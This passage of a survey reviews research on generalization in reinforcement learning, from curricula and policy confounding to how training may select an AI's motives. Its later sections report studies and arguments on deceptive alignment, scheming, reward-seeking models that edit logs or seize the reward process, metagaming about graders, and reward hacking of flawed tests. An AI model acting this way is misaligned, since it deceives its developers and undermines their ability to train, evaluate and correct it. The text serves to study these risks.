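Garcin and colleagues instead ground the generator in a sample of levels from the deployment distribution, so their method, DRED, needs no explicit description of that distribution. It trains a generative model on the 512 original levels and makes new levels by blending pairs of the originals, so moss still tends to lie near the goal. DRED agents scored 0.92 on the original levels and 0.82 on the test levels, compared with 0.67 for uniform sampling. On unusual levels with much less moss, they scored 0.74 against 0.32. The drawback is that the model would also preserve misleading patterns. If the cheese were in the corner in all 512 levels, it would very likely be there in the new levels too.

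DRED also uses *mixed sampling*: the agent practises mainly on the original levels early in training, and generated ones come in gradually. To test how much this matters, Garcin and colleagues replaced the generative model with ACCEL's random edits. The agents still scored 0.77 on the test levels with mixed sampling, but 0.49 without it, although the original levels were in the buffer from the start. Mixing accounted for more of the improvement than the generative model did.

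*DeliveryGym* (2026) offers some further support. Its curriculum targeted three known weaknesses, including traffic violations and poor handling of competing orders, by devoting part of an agent's practice to whichever was currently worst. After 100 updates, the agent earned 18% more on evaluation shifts than one trained with uniform sampling, and 14% more than one whose targeted practice was chosen at random.

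Mixing original mazes with those the adversary selects weakens the worst-case guarantee of robust PLR, but it need not stop the curriculum from correcting a goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of the original mazes and 50% of those the adversary selects. An even mixture would contain about 25% distinguishing levels, well above the roughly 10% at which domain randomization stopped producing corner-seeking mice.

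For hidden settings, however, an even mixture may have no effect. If half of the fruit levels have the true odds, the adversary can still push the overall share of apple levels as high as 85%, above the 77% at which the agent becomes indifferent. The equilibrium policy changes only when the adversary controls less than about 23% of the levels.

The most direct remedy, where possible, is to let the agent observe the hidden setting. Jiang and colleagues point out that curricula over goals avoid this kind of shift if the agent is told its goal. Likewise, a car with a sensor for black ice could train on any number of icy tracks and still drive at full speed on a dry road. The car would need the same sensor after deployment, however, and no sensor can reveal something that is still undecided when the agent has to act.

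## Correlations that the agent's own policy creates

An agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so a cue can become reliable during training even though the levels stay the same. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use the term *policy confounding* for this kind of correlation between observations and rewards, which exists only because of how the agent behaves.

They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee or makes copies. The shortest way to the coffee machine avoids the printer room, so the robot normally enters that room only when someone wants copies. When something blocks the short way, the robot goes through the printer room on a coffee order and comes back with copies. The robot's own choice of route created this misleading cue, whereas in CoinRun the designers created it by fixing the coin's position.

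### A signal the agent stops remembering

In the Frozen T-Maze of Suau and colleagues, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and has to remember it and walk to the goal of the same colour. The agent always sees its own location. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step.

Once the agent always takes the upper path on green and the lower path on purple, it no longer needs that memory, because it can tell the signal from its location. Suppose both signals are equally common. If the agent chooses its path at random, its location gives no information about the signal. If it takes the matching path 90% of the time, its location predicts the signal 90% of the time. The researchers fixed how often colour agreed with the label in the coloured digits, but here the agent's policy determines how often location agrees with the signal and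 can raise that rate to 100%.

Comparing training environments might not expose this cue. If the agent follows the same two paths in every level, location predicts the correct goal equally well in each, so invariant risk minimization does not penalize relying on it.

To define policy confounding, let $\Phi(s)$ be the features of state $s$ that the agent's network uses. A policy $\pi$ confounds these features if, for some state $s$ and action $a$,

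$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward for $a$ in the states with those features that the agent actually reaches under $\pi$. On the right, the *do-operator*, a notation from causal inference, stands for an intervention: put the agent in any state with those features, whether or not its policy would ever lead there. An agent that follows its usual paths always earns 1 at the green goal. An agent that someone simply places there may earn 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

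### Performance off the usual path

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds, tested them in altered versions that forced them off their usual path, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

| World | What the agent can ignore on its usual path | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal, after the first move | Ice makes it slip between the upper and lower paths |
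| Key2Door | Whether it has already collected the key | It starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | A sign forces it into the other row |

They compared two learning algorithms. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from what the current policy has just done. DQN is *off-policy* and also learns from older experiences stored in a replay buffer.

PPO's returns in the altered worlds first rose with its training returns, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences kept doing well in both the training and altered worlds long after it had found the best route. With a buffer of 10,000, its performance in the altered worlds declined, because the buffer soon held experiences only from recent, very similar policies.

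To check that the PPO agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues switched its colour in the agents' observation history and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch changed them a lot near the goals. After 100,000 steps, it affected only the first move. The agents had learned a correct rule and then lost it, and the loss did not show in their return on the usual path.

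Random actions can help the agent retain the rule. When they replaced 20% of the agent's choices, PPO no longer deteriorated in the T-Maze. Noise also helped in Diversion, but not enough in Key2Door. This may be because the agent rarely reaches the door without the key. In a slightly different version of Key2Door, an agent that takes the best action 80% of the time has the key on 99.7% of its visits to the square beside the door (Suau, 2025, *Breaking Habits*). A few random moves can carry an agent from one path of the T-Maze to the other, but reaching the door without the key takes a long run of mistakes. More noise would produce more visits without the key, but too much can change which route is best.

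Suau and colleagues built these worlds to show the effect and do not claim to know how common it is elsewhere. But they cite earlier findings in larger environments that fit their account, such as game-playing agents that relied on the on-screen timer or background clouds to tell how far they had got.

### How the advantage function gives rare experiences more weight

PPO fails partly because of how it scores actions. Many on-policy methods make an action more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is its average return from that state. Researchers usually subtract $V^\pi(s)$ to make the updates less noisy, but Suau shows that subtracting it also counteracts policy confounding.

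If the network uses only the features $\Phi(s)$, its value estimate is an average over all the states that share them. The advantage then equals

$$A_\Phi^\pi(s,a)=\big(1-P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde Q\big),$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the average return over all the other combinations of state and action that fit the same features. $P$ is the share of the agent's experience with those features that this particular combination makes up. If the combination accounts for 99% of that experience, the factor $1-P$ shrinks its update to a hundredth of the difference in returns. A combination that accounts for 1% keeps almost its full weight.

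Suppose the agent in Key2Door looks only at its location and is standing beside the door. Moving right earns a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. Suau calculated the advantages for policies of increasing skill.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key beside the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
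| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent trained on raw $Q$-values gets an update of weight 1 every time it moves right with the key and no update when it moves right without it, so nothing directly discourages the mistake. When it is trained on advantages instead, the usual success soon has almost no effect, while the rare mistake is strongly corrected.

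Averaged over unlimited data, the two scores give the same update. They differ in practice because training uses small batches, and a batch may contain no visit to the door without the key. Consistent with this, larger batches helped agents trained on $Q$-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

Suau ran PPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE, in the same three worlds, again with 10 seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual paths, whereas agents trained on $Q$-values did badly off them. In the T-Maze, the advantage-trained agents also kept using varied routes.

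This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes the discrepancy to the way most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contains mostly familiar successes, their tiny advantages become large again. Disabling the rescaling restored good performance off the path. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks. The weighting can only magnify experiences the agent has had, so if the agent never reaches the door without the key, there is no such experience to magnify.

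### Exploration as an experiment

An agent's control over its data can also break a correlation. If the agent walks the upper path after a purple signal, it performs the intervention that the do-operator describes and learns that the path does not determine the correct goal. A classifier cannot intervene in this way, for example by moving the cow to the beach to see whether the label changes.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped world, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and must reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm. Along the shortest routes, the colour perfectly predicts which way to move, so the agent can learn a rule for each colour and then fail on a white background. If it first wanders to the other arms, it sees every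 colour with every correct move, and the correlation disappears even though the four levels haven't changed.

The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, and the agent then learns to solve the level from wherever it ends up. This improved test performance with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms on several benchmarks. In a four-room maze, adding random moves to DQN's replay buffer helped only slightly and made the agent's value estimates less accurate. A wrong estimate can introduce a false correlation of its own. Explore-Go helped more and kept the estimates accurate.

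Exploration can also help when there is no misleading cue. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid, always starting from the same corner, and tested them from a different one. The agents stored a separate value for every square and action, so they could not ignore features or confuse one square with another. Some agents occasionally moved at random, while others favoured actions they had seldom tried. Both kinds soon found the best route in training, but over 100 runs only those that favoured seldom-tried actions reliably found the best route from the new corner. The agents that occasionally moved at random had not learned enough about squares away from their training route.

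This problem is easier than the one with the white background, because the agent could have reached the new corner during training. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Weltevrede and colleagues, calls such test cases reachable. Exploration fills in missing knowledge about reachable situations, but in the cross-shaped world, exploration has to improve a rule that the agent will apply to situations it could never have visited.

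For larger problems, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu developed EDE, which sends the agent towards situations whose value is uncertain for lack of data. On Procgen, EDE achieved almost three times the median test score of the method it builds on. An agent that also sought out situations with inherently random outcomes did much worse. Regret-based curricula have a similar problem when they keep choosing levels whose regret cannot fall.

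### When the agent should check before acting

Actions can also provide information after training, but ordinary training may not teach the agent to use them for this. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads 20% of new maps, peeking is the better policy in new zoos.

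The map is accurate in every zoo, so neither more varied cues nor an invariance test would give a reason to reject it. The robot fails because training never made it uncertain about the maps it had already learned.

Ghosh and colleagues show the same effect in an image-labelling task where the agent keeps guessing until it is right and loses 1 for each wrong guess. A DQN agent that misread a new image repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Suppose the agent should give one label an 80% chance of being right and another 20%. If it always guesses the first label, it never finishes in a fifth of cases. If it switches after a mistake, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by choosing labels with probabilities proportional to the square roots of their chances of being right, here two-thirds and one-third, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

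The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how unsure the agent should be. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness without regard to this uncertainty can fail badly. Their method, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping samples of levels and penalises disagreement between each policy and a combination of them all. With 200 training levels, LEEP outperformed PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's test return fell below that of the untrained agent, while LEEP avoided the decline.

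### Fixed answers against a model's own attempts

With language models, researchers can test more directly what changes when a system produces its own data. They can train the same network by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), where it learns to reproduce a set of example answers, or by on-policy reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own latest attempts.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), an influential early comparison, reports that skills carried over to new settings after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In one experiment, models played an arithmetic card game with black suits in training and red suits in the test. In another, they navigated streets in New York in training and in other cities in the test.

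In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) later traced much of this gap to the example answers. They trained models to solve box-pushing puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use numbers instead. Success under the new instructions rose briefly during training, then fell to almost zero. When Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions but accepted the old words, success was close to its usual level, so the models could still solve the puzzles.

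The curve resembles the rise and fall of PPO in the grid worlds, but the dataset caused this one. The instructions never varied, so the models learned to ignore them. Giving the four moves random names in each example largely solved the problem. With both random names and worked reasoning in the example answers, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the tasks tested. Variety in fixed data therefore worked much as expected from the invariance argument.

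The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that reinforcement learning usually sees several attempts at each problem while SFT sees one answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per problem scored lower than reinforcement learning. SFT caught up when it was trained on about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning used, including many with wrong final answers. The larger datasets contained more of the rare methods for solving a problem.

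Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) performed better when 90% of the answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from a stronger model. This shows that a fixed dataset can be enough, but producing most of the best dataset required an agent to act first.

Some earlier comparisons also stopped SFT too soon. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance outside mathematics often fell at first and then recovered. After eight passes through about 20,000 worked solutions, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. The same training made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Longer training helped here because the data stayed varied, whereas in the T-Maze the data narrowed as training went on.

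The gap between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning has been harder to close for robots. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier result in which robots succeeded in about 75% of unfamiliar situations after reinforcement learning and about 55% after SFT. In a rerun, a better version of SFT still did clearly worse than reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a robot's small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, whereas reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering.

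Models also forget less when they train on on-policy data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. A model that learns from its own attempts tends to reach a nearby solution, while SFT can pull it towards a distant one. In a small test with images of digits, SFT on labels chosen to require the least change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the data mattered more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with language models. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers from the original model alone were not enough.

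On-policy data protect a pretrained language model because they keep changes to it small, which preserves the many abilities it starts with. The same kind of data caused trouble in the T-Maze, where the agent started with no abilities and lost a rule that its own route had made unnecessary. Staying close to the original language model would also preserve any unwanted behaviour that training does not penalise.

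*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning also benefits from concentrating on examples of medium difficulty. It found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on hard examples made performance in unfamiliar settings significantly worse. Like selecting tasks by learnability scores, concentrating on medium difficulty could leave out the tasks that would correct a wrong goal.

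### What an environment generator can reach

A level generator helps against policy confounding only if its parameters can push the agent off its usual path. In the T-Maze, the generator could add ice after the agent has seen the signal. Changing the length of the corridor, or how often the signal is green, would leave the agent on the same two paths. Starting the agent halfway along the maze would not help either, because it would never have seen the signal. In Key2Door, however, moving the starting point would help.

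If ice is one of the parameters, a search for high-regret levels could work well. Ice does little harm while the agent still remembers the signal. Once the agent relies on its location, a slip can send it to the wrong goal, where it gets −1 instead of 1. Regret in the icy levels therefore grows as the agent forms this habit, and an adaptive curriculum can respond by choosing those levels more often.

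Some imperfect estimates of regret might be good enough. An estimate based on the agent's best past return will miss the failure if a mouse has never found the displaced cheese. But the T-Maze agent could handle the ice earlier in training. If the curriculum tried an icy level then, it recorded a high return, so the estimate will rise when the agent's latest return on that level falls. This follows from the formula, but Suau and colleagues did not test adaptive curricula.

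DQN's large replay buffer stores experience from earlier policies, including walks along the "wrong" path. Prioritized level replay is not a substitute for this buffer because it stores only the levels, which the agent replays with its current policy. If an old level has no ice, the agent takes its usual path and produces more of the data that made it forget the signal.

The designer also has to think of the right kind of disturbance. An office simulator could vary the furniture, the lighting and the position of the coffee machine in thousands of ways without sending the robot through the printer room on a coffee order. Blocking the corridor in some of those offices would make the robot take that route.

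## What changes when training is meant to fix a goal

When a robot brings back copies instead of coffee, its designer can see the mistake and look for the situations that cause it. But a wrong goal may cause no visible mistake in training. Two agents can pursue different goals and still behave identically in every training level, and reinforcement learning then treats them alike because it responds only to behaviour.

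### Goals that call for the same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies a learner that infers a reward function from data, such as an expert's behaviour. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, and the paper identifies which ones.

Some differences between reward functions never affect the best behaviour. Suppose the designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every square $s$ of the maze, with zero wherever an episode ends, and adds a bonus each time the mouse moves from $s$ to $s'$:

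$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting square. Every route from that square gets the same total bonus, so in every maze the bonuses leave the best route unchanged. No choice of levels can show whether a perfectly competent mouse is following $R$ or $R'$, but the difference would never matter.

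Other differences matter in some mazes and not in others. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a single environment, the full set of best policies is compatible with a reward function $R'$ exactly when some set of values $\Psi(s)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality only for the moves that are best under the original reward. In other words, one can pick any value for each square, then choose rewards so that the best moves achieve that value and all other moves fall short. If the cheese is in the corner, a reward for reaching the corner can meet this condition. If the cheese is elsewhere, it usually can't.

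This is a good reason to vary the levels. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, provided each rules out something that the other allows. They suggest combining data from several environments.

Two reward functions that agree in the training environments can disagree in a new one. Suppose a door in the training mazes leads to the left or right room with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 for either room, and another gives 10 for the left room and 0 for the right. Going through the door is worth 5 on average under both. In a new maze where the door leads left 90% of the time, it is worth 5 under the first function and 9 under the second. If the mouse could earn 7 there by staying put, its best choice would be to stay under the first function and to go through the door under the second.

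Skalse and colleagues show that, for a broad class of data sources, the inferred reward can be essentially anything wherever the probabilities of moving between states have changed. This result depends on letting rewards vary with where the agent ends up, as in the example of the door.

A trained agent's goal presents the same difficulty. The agent's behaviour rules out only the goals that would have required it to act differently in the situations it has met.

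### Cheese, corner and recorded reward

Besides the cheese and the corner, the mouse could be seeking *recorded reward*, the number the training algorithm uses. Normally the software records a reward when the mouse reaches the cheese. Suppose a faulty floor tile near the start also triggers a reward in a few mazes. The table uses invented numbers to show each goal's regret, measured in recorded reward.

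| Level | Seek the cheese | Seek the corner | Seek recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, faulty tile near the start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Moving the cheese exposes the corner-seeking mouse. No change to the maze can raise the regret of a mouse that seeks recorded reward and knows how to get it, because that mouse has no regret by definition. If the designer penalises stepping on the tile, the penalty becomes part of the recorded reward and the mouse avoids the tile.

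If the software never makes a mistake, the cheese-seeking and reward-seeking mice are equally good in every level, and the minimax-regret guarantee, which assumes a correct reward, covers both. Both will fetch the cheese in any deployment level that the free parameters can describe, so the designer may not care which one training has produced. The difference could matter after deployment if nobody still records rewards or if the mouse finds a way to alter the record.

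If the software does make mistakes, training favours the reward-seeking mouse, and a search for high-regret levels strengthens this effect. Once the mouse reliably goes to the cheese, the faulty tile is the only thing in the table that still produces regret, so an adversary would pick the mazes that contain it. The search that corrected the mouse's goal could then undo the correction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels instead of trusting the reward there.

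Even then, the mouse might learn only to like both cheese and that kind of tile, which would work as well in these mazes as seeking reward in general.

"Recorded reward" is also ambiguous. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes the reward that training uses from the copy stored in the log files. A system that wants a high number in the logs does well in training as long as doing the task is its best option. If it can edit the logs, it may do that instead, and training will no longer reinforce its motivation.

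### Why varied training might select for the wrong motive

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues used the term *deceptive alignment* for an agent that behaves well in training to protect a different goal. They gave three conditions: the agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that training can change it, and expect that threat to end at some point. Good behaviour then serves almost any long-term goal, so varying the levels would not reveal which goal the agent has.

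Cotra's *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022) focuses more on errors in the reward. It describes a capable model trained on many tasks with human feedback. People sometimes rate a pleasing answer higher than an honest one. A model that works out what will get a high rating, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", therefore scores better than an honest model.

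In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith compares agents that want reward in the current episode with *schemers*, which perform well in training so that they can gain power later. Both could be dangerous. An agent that wants reward might try to seize control of the reward process if that would get it more reward. Carlsmith still considers schemers the most frightening.

*The behavioral selection model* puts these arguments into one framework. It describes three kinds of motivation that could produce the highest possible reward:

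- seeking reward, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over the system's later behaviour;
- scheming for some goal that the system can reach only if training preserves it;
- a patchwork of narrower motivations that together recommend the best-scoring action in every training situation.

The motivation the developer intended may not be among those that earn the highest reward. If some of a coding task's tests are wrong, a system that tries to write correct code scores lower than one that tries to pass every test. The post treats this as a disadvantage for the intended motivation, but not a decisive one, because training does not push any system all the way to the highest possible reward.

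The argument that variety in particular favours reward-seeking relies on reward-seeking being general. *Physics of RL* supposes that a model approaches each task either by reasoning about reward or by using skills specific to the task. Each approach improves with practice, and the one the model uses more often gets more practice. Both could eventually reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which improves faster.

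In a single environment, reasoning about reward can prevail over skills specific to that environment if it starts out more successful or improves faster. With many environments, what the model learns in one also helps in similar ones. If reasoning about reward has an average advantage at the start and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments makes it more likely to prevail. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more environments it needs, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

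These results depend on assumptions that nobody has measured in real training. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a system that reasons about reward. A commenter on the post objects that reward-seeking is not the only thing that generalises well, since arithmetic does too. The commenter adds that if reasoning about reward only works by drawing on ordinary skills, training might improve those skills instead. Variety should favour general habits over narrow ones, but showing that the general habit will be reward-seeking takes a further argument.

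### Simplicity and the order of learning

Simplicity doesn't clearly favour one motivation over another. A single motivation like reward-seeking might take fewer parameters than a separate motivation for every kind of task. Scheming may also seem likely because a huge number of different long-term goals would lead to it, but a commenter on *The behavioral selection model* argues that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Schemers also have to reason from a distant goal to the current task, and training may favour quicker ways of reaching the same action.

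The intended goal could also start with an advantage, because language models learn human concepts from text before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can describe the behaviour they want in writing.

How much a head start matters is the subject of Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. In its simplest model, a policy chooses behaviour $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, determined by a parameter $\theta_i$. Policy-gradient training changes the parameter at the rate

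$$\dot\theta_i=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the behaviour's reward and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. If behaviours $a$ and $b$ both earn the highest reward $r^*$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(r^*-\bar r).$$

Training can only reinforce what the system does, so it more often reinforces whichever of the two behaviors is more common at the start. That behavior then becomes more and more common relative to the other.

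Geodesic applies the same equation to motives. Suppose an aligned motive starts at 6% and a misaligned one at 4%, and both solve every training task. The remaining 90% is a third way of thinking that always fails. When the success rate reaches 99%, the equation gives the following results.

| Start: aligned | Start: misaligned | End: aligned | End: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 91.5% | 7.5% |
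| 4% | 6% | 7.5% | 91.5% |

The success rate rises along the same curve under either motive, so nobody could tell from the training results which one the agent has. The difference would show only where the two motives lead to different actions.

The intended behaviour's head start is less secure when the wrong behaviour earns more reward. Geodesic gives an example in which honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve every problem, while cheating always earns 1. If 10% of attempts are honest and 2% are cheating at the start, the share of honest attempts initially grows almost four times as fast as the share of cheating. But once the model rarely fails, the average reward approaches 0.8, so honest attempts no longer earn more than average. Cheating still earns more, and in this example it eventually takes over.

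Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance in the first few steps can also affect which behaviour is learned. Geodesic stresses that the model proves nothing about language models, and because it has only one task, it cannot show the effect of task variety. But an experiment with language models supports the idea that the starting point matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models that had the same alignment training learned different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

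A more basic objection to the reward-seeking argument is that an agent need not have any concept of reward. *Physics of RL* points out that an agent could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation. On this view, reward strengthens whatever habits led to it, so the result depends on what the agent happened to try. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a system that, after being penalised a few times for an obvious trick, may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Training may therefore never produce a reward-seeking policy, even if that policy would have zero regret in every level.

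### Looking for reward-seeking in language models

Training doesn't penalize reward-seeking, so researchers have to look for it another way. *The behavioral selection model* proposes an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A system that wants reward should accept. The test wouldn't expose a schemer, which would refuse in order to get deployed. Developers also can't use such tests to train reward-seeking away, because keeping their promise would reinforce the harmful or unproductive action.

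Another method is to train models on synthetic documents that give them contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Behaviour that follows the belief is evidence of reward-seeking. They check, for example, whether the model uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code.

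This tests whether a model is pursuing recorded reward, just as moving the cheese tested whether an agent was heading for the corner. The task stays the same, but pleasing the grader now requires different behaviour. The evidence is still open to interpretation, because a helpful model might treat the grader's preferences as a clue to what its developers want.

In a study with OpenAI, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over the course of training. The resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn more reward. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), limits its first measurements to coding, where tests make it fairly clear what the grader will reward and where companies train models heavily. It warns that a model could seek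 reward when coding but not in conversation, or the reverse.

Models also sometimes reason openly about how they are being graded. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and found elaborate forms of it by the end of training aimed at improving capabilities. In some scenarios, researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Such reasoning increased during part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training began, according to the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*.

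Reasoning about reward doesn't always lead to high reward. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model correctly recognises that it is being tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. A reward-seeker that misjudges the grader has positive regret, so training can correct the misjudgement, which would make the model a more accurate reward-seeker.

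Other evidence concerns *reward hacking*, or scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which language models could do this, five of them unrelated to coding. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate, but a larger reasoning budget had only a weak effect.

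In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly, if at all, across many variations of reinforcement learning, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. This fits the view that a flaw in the reward matters only once the model has found it.

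Neither result shows what motivates the models, since a model may exploit a flawed test out of habit, without caring about reward in other situations. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations. The later post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out an important influence, because a capable system may also reflect on its motivations and change them.

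### How earlier goals survive later training

If starting points matter, so does the order of a curriculum. Brown and Young's mouse-like agents show this most clearly, because Brown and Young could vary the order systematically. They trained 108 agents on one or two goals in succession, then another 190 with different training histories, some of which included unrewarded objects called distractors.

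In training, the agents only ever had one object to seek at a time, so nothing required their choices between unfamiliar objects to be as consistent as they were. Their choices were also probabilistic. Skalse and colleagues prove that certain kinds of noisy choice reveal more about a reward function than perfect behaviour does, because how often an agent makes mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one option over another.

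Brown and Young explain the choices with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Training on a goal raises the values of its colour and shape equally until the object is worth a fixed amount, here 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
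| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An agent trained first on the red diamond already values red when it meets the red cross. The cross shape therefore gains only half as much value as it would have without the earlier training. The diamond shape keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If both objects later appear together, the red diamond has a value of 1.25 and the red cross only 1, so the agent should prefer its old goal.

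This simplified version also explains when order matters. If the goals have no feature in common, such as a blue diamond and a red cross, training on one does not change the other's values, so the order makes no difference. Brown and Young found strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature. In their full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

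A comparison of model versions that used different parts of the training history tested how much that history mattered. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Information used | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
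| None (uniform guess) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order made them only slightly worse. This suggests that what an agent trains on in a curriculum matters more than the order, although the order can matter a lot for goals that share features.

The simplified model also shows how mazes that contain both objects can correct an old preference. If the agent reaches the goal with probability $p_g$ and the distractor with probability $p_d$, each training step changes the values in proportion to

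$$(1-p_g)\,\phi_g-p_d\,\phi_d,$$

where $\phi_g$ and $\phi_d$ list the features of the goal and the distractor. Suppose the red cross earns reward and the red diamond does not. The cross gains value and the diamond loses it. Red changes only in proportion to $1-p_g-p_d$, the chance that the agent reaches neither object. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of them, nearly all of the learning concerns the shapes, which is where the two goals differ. A distinguishing level should therefore be able to correct a proxy goal even late in training, as long as the agent sometimes reaches the right object.

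Variety in training can also widen the range of things an agent pursues. Agents trained on more distinct features pursued more of the unfamiliar objects. If the aim is for an agent to pursue only the intended goal, this is a reason to vary the goal's surroundings while keeping the goal itself the same.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one kind of task and a single random seed per agent. Their agents also saw only pictures of mazes and had no information about how training worked, so the experiments can't show whether a more knowledgeable agent would have learned to seek reward itself.

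### Wider effects of reward hacking

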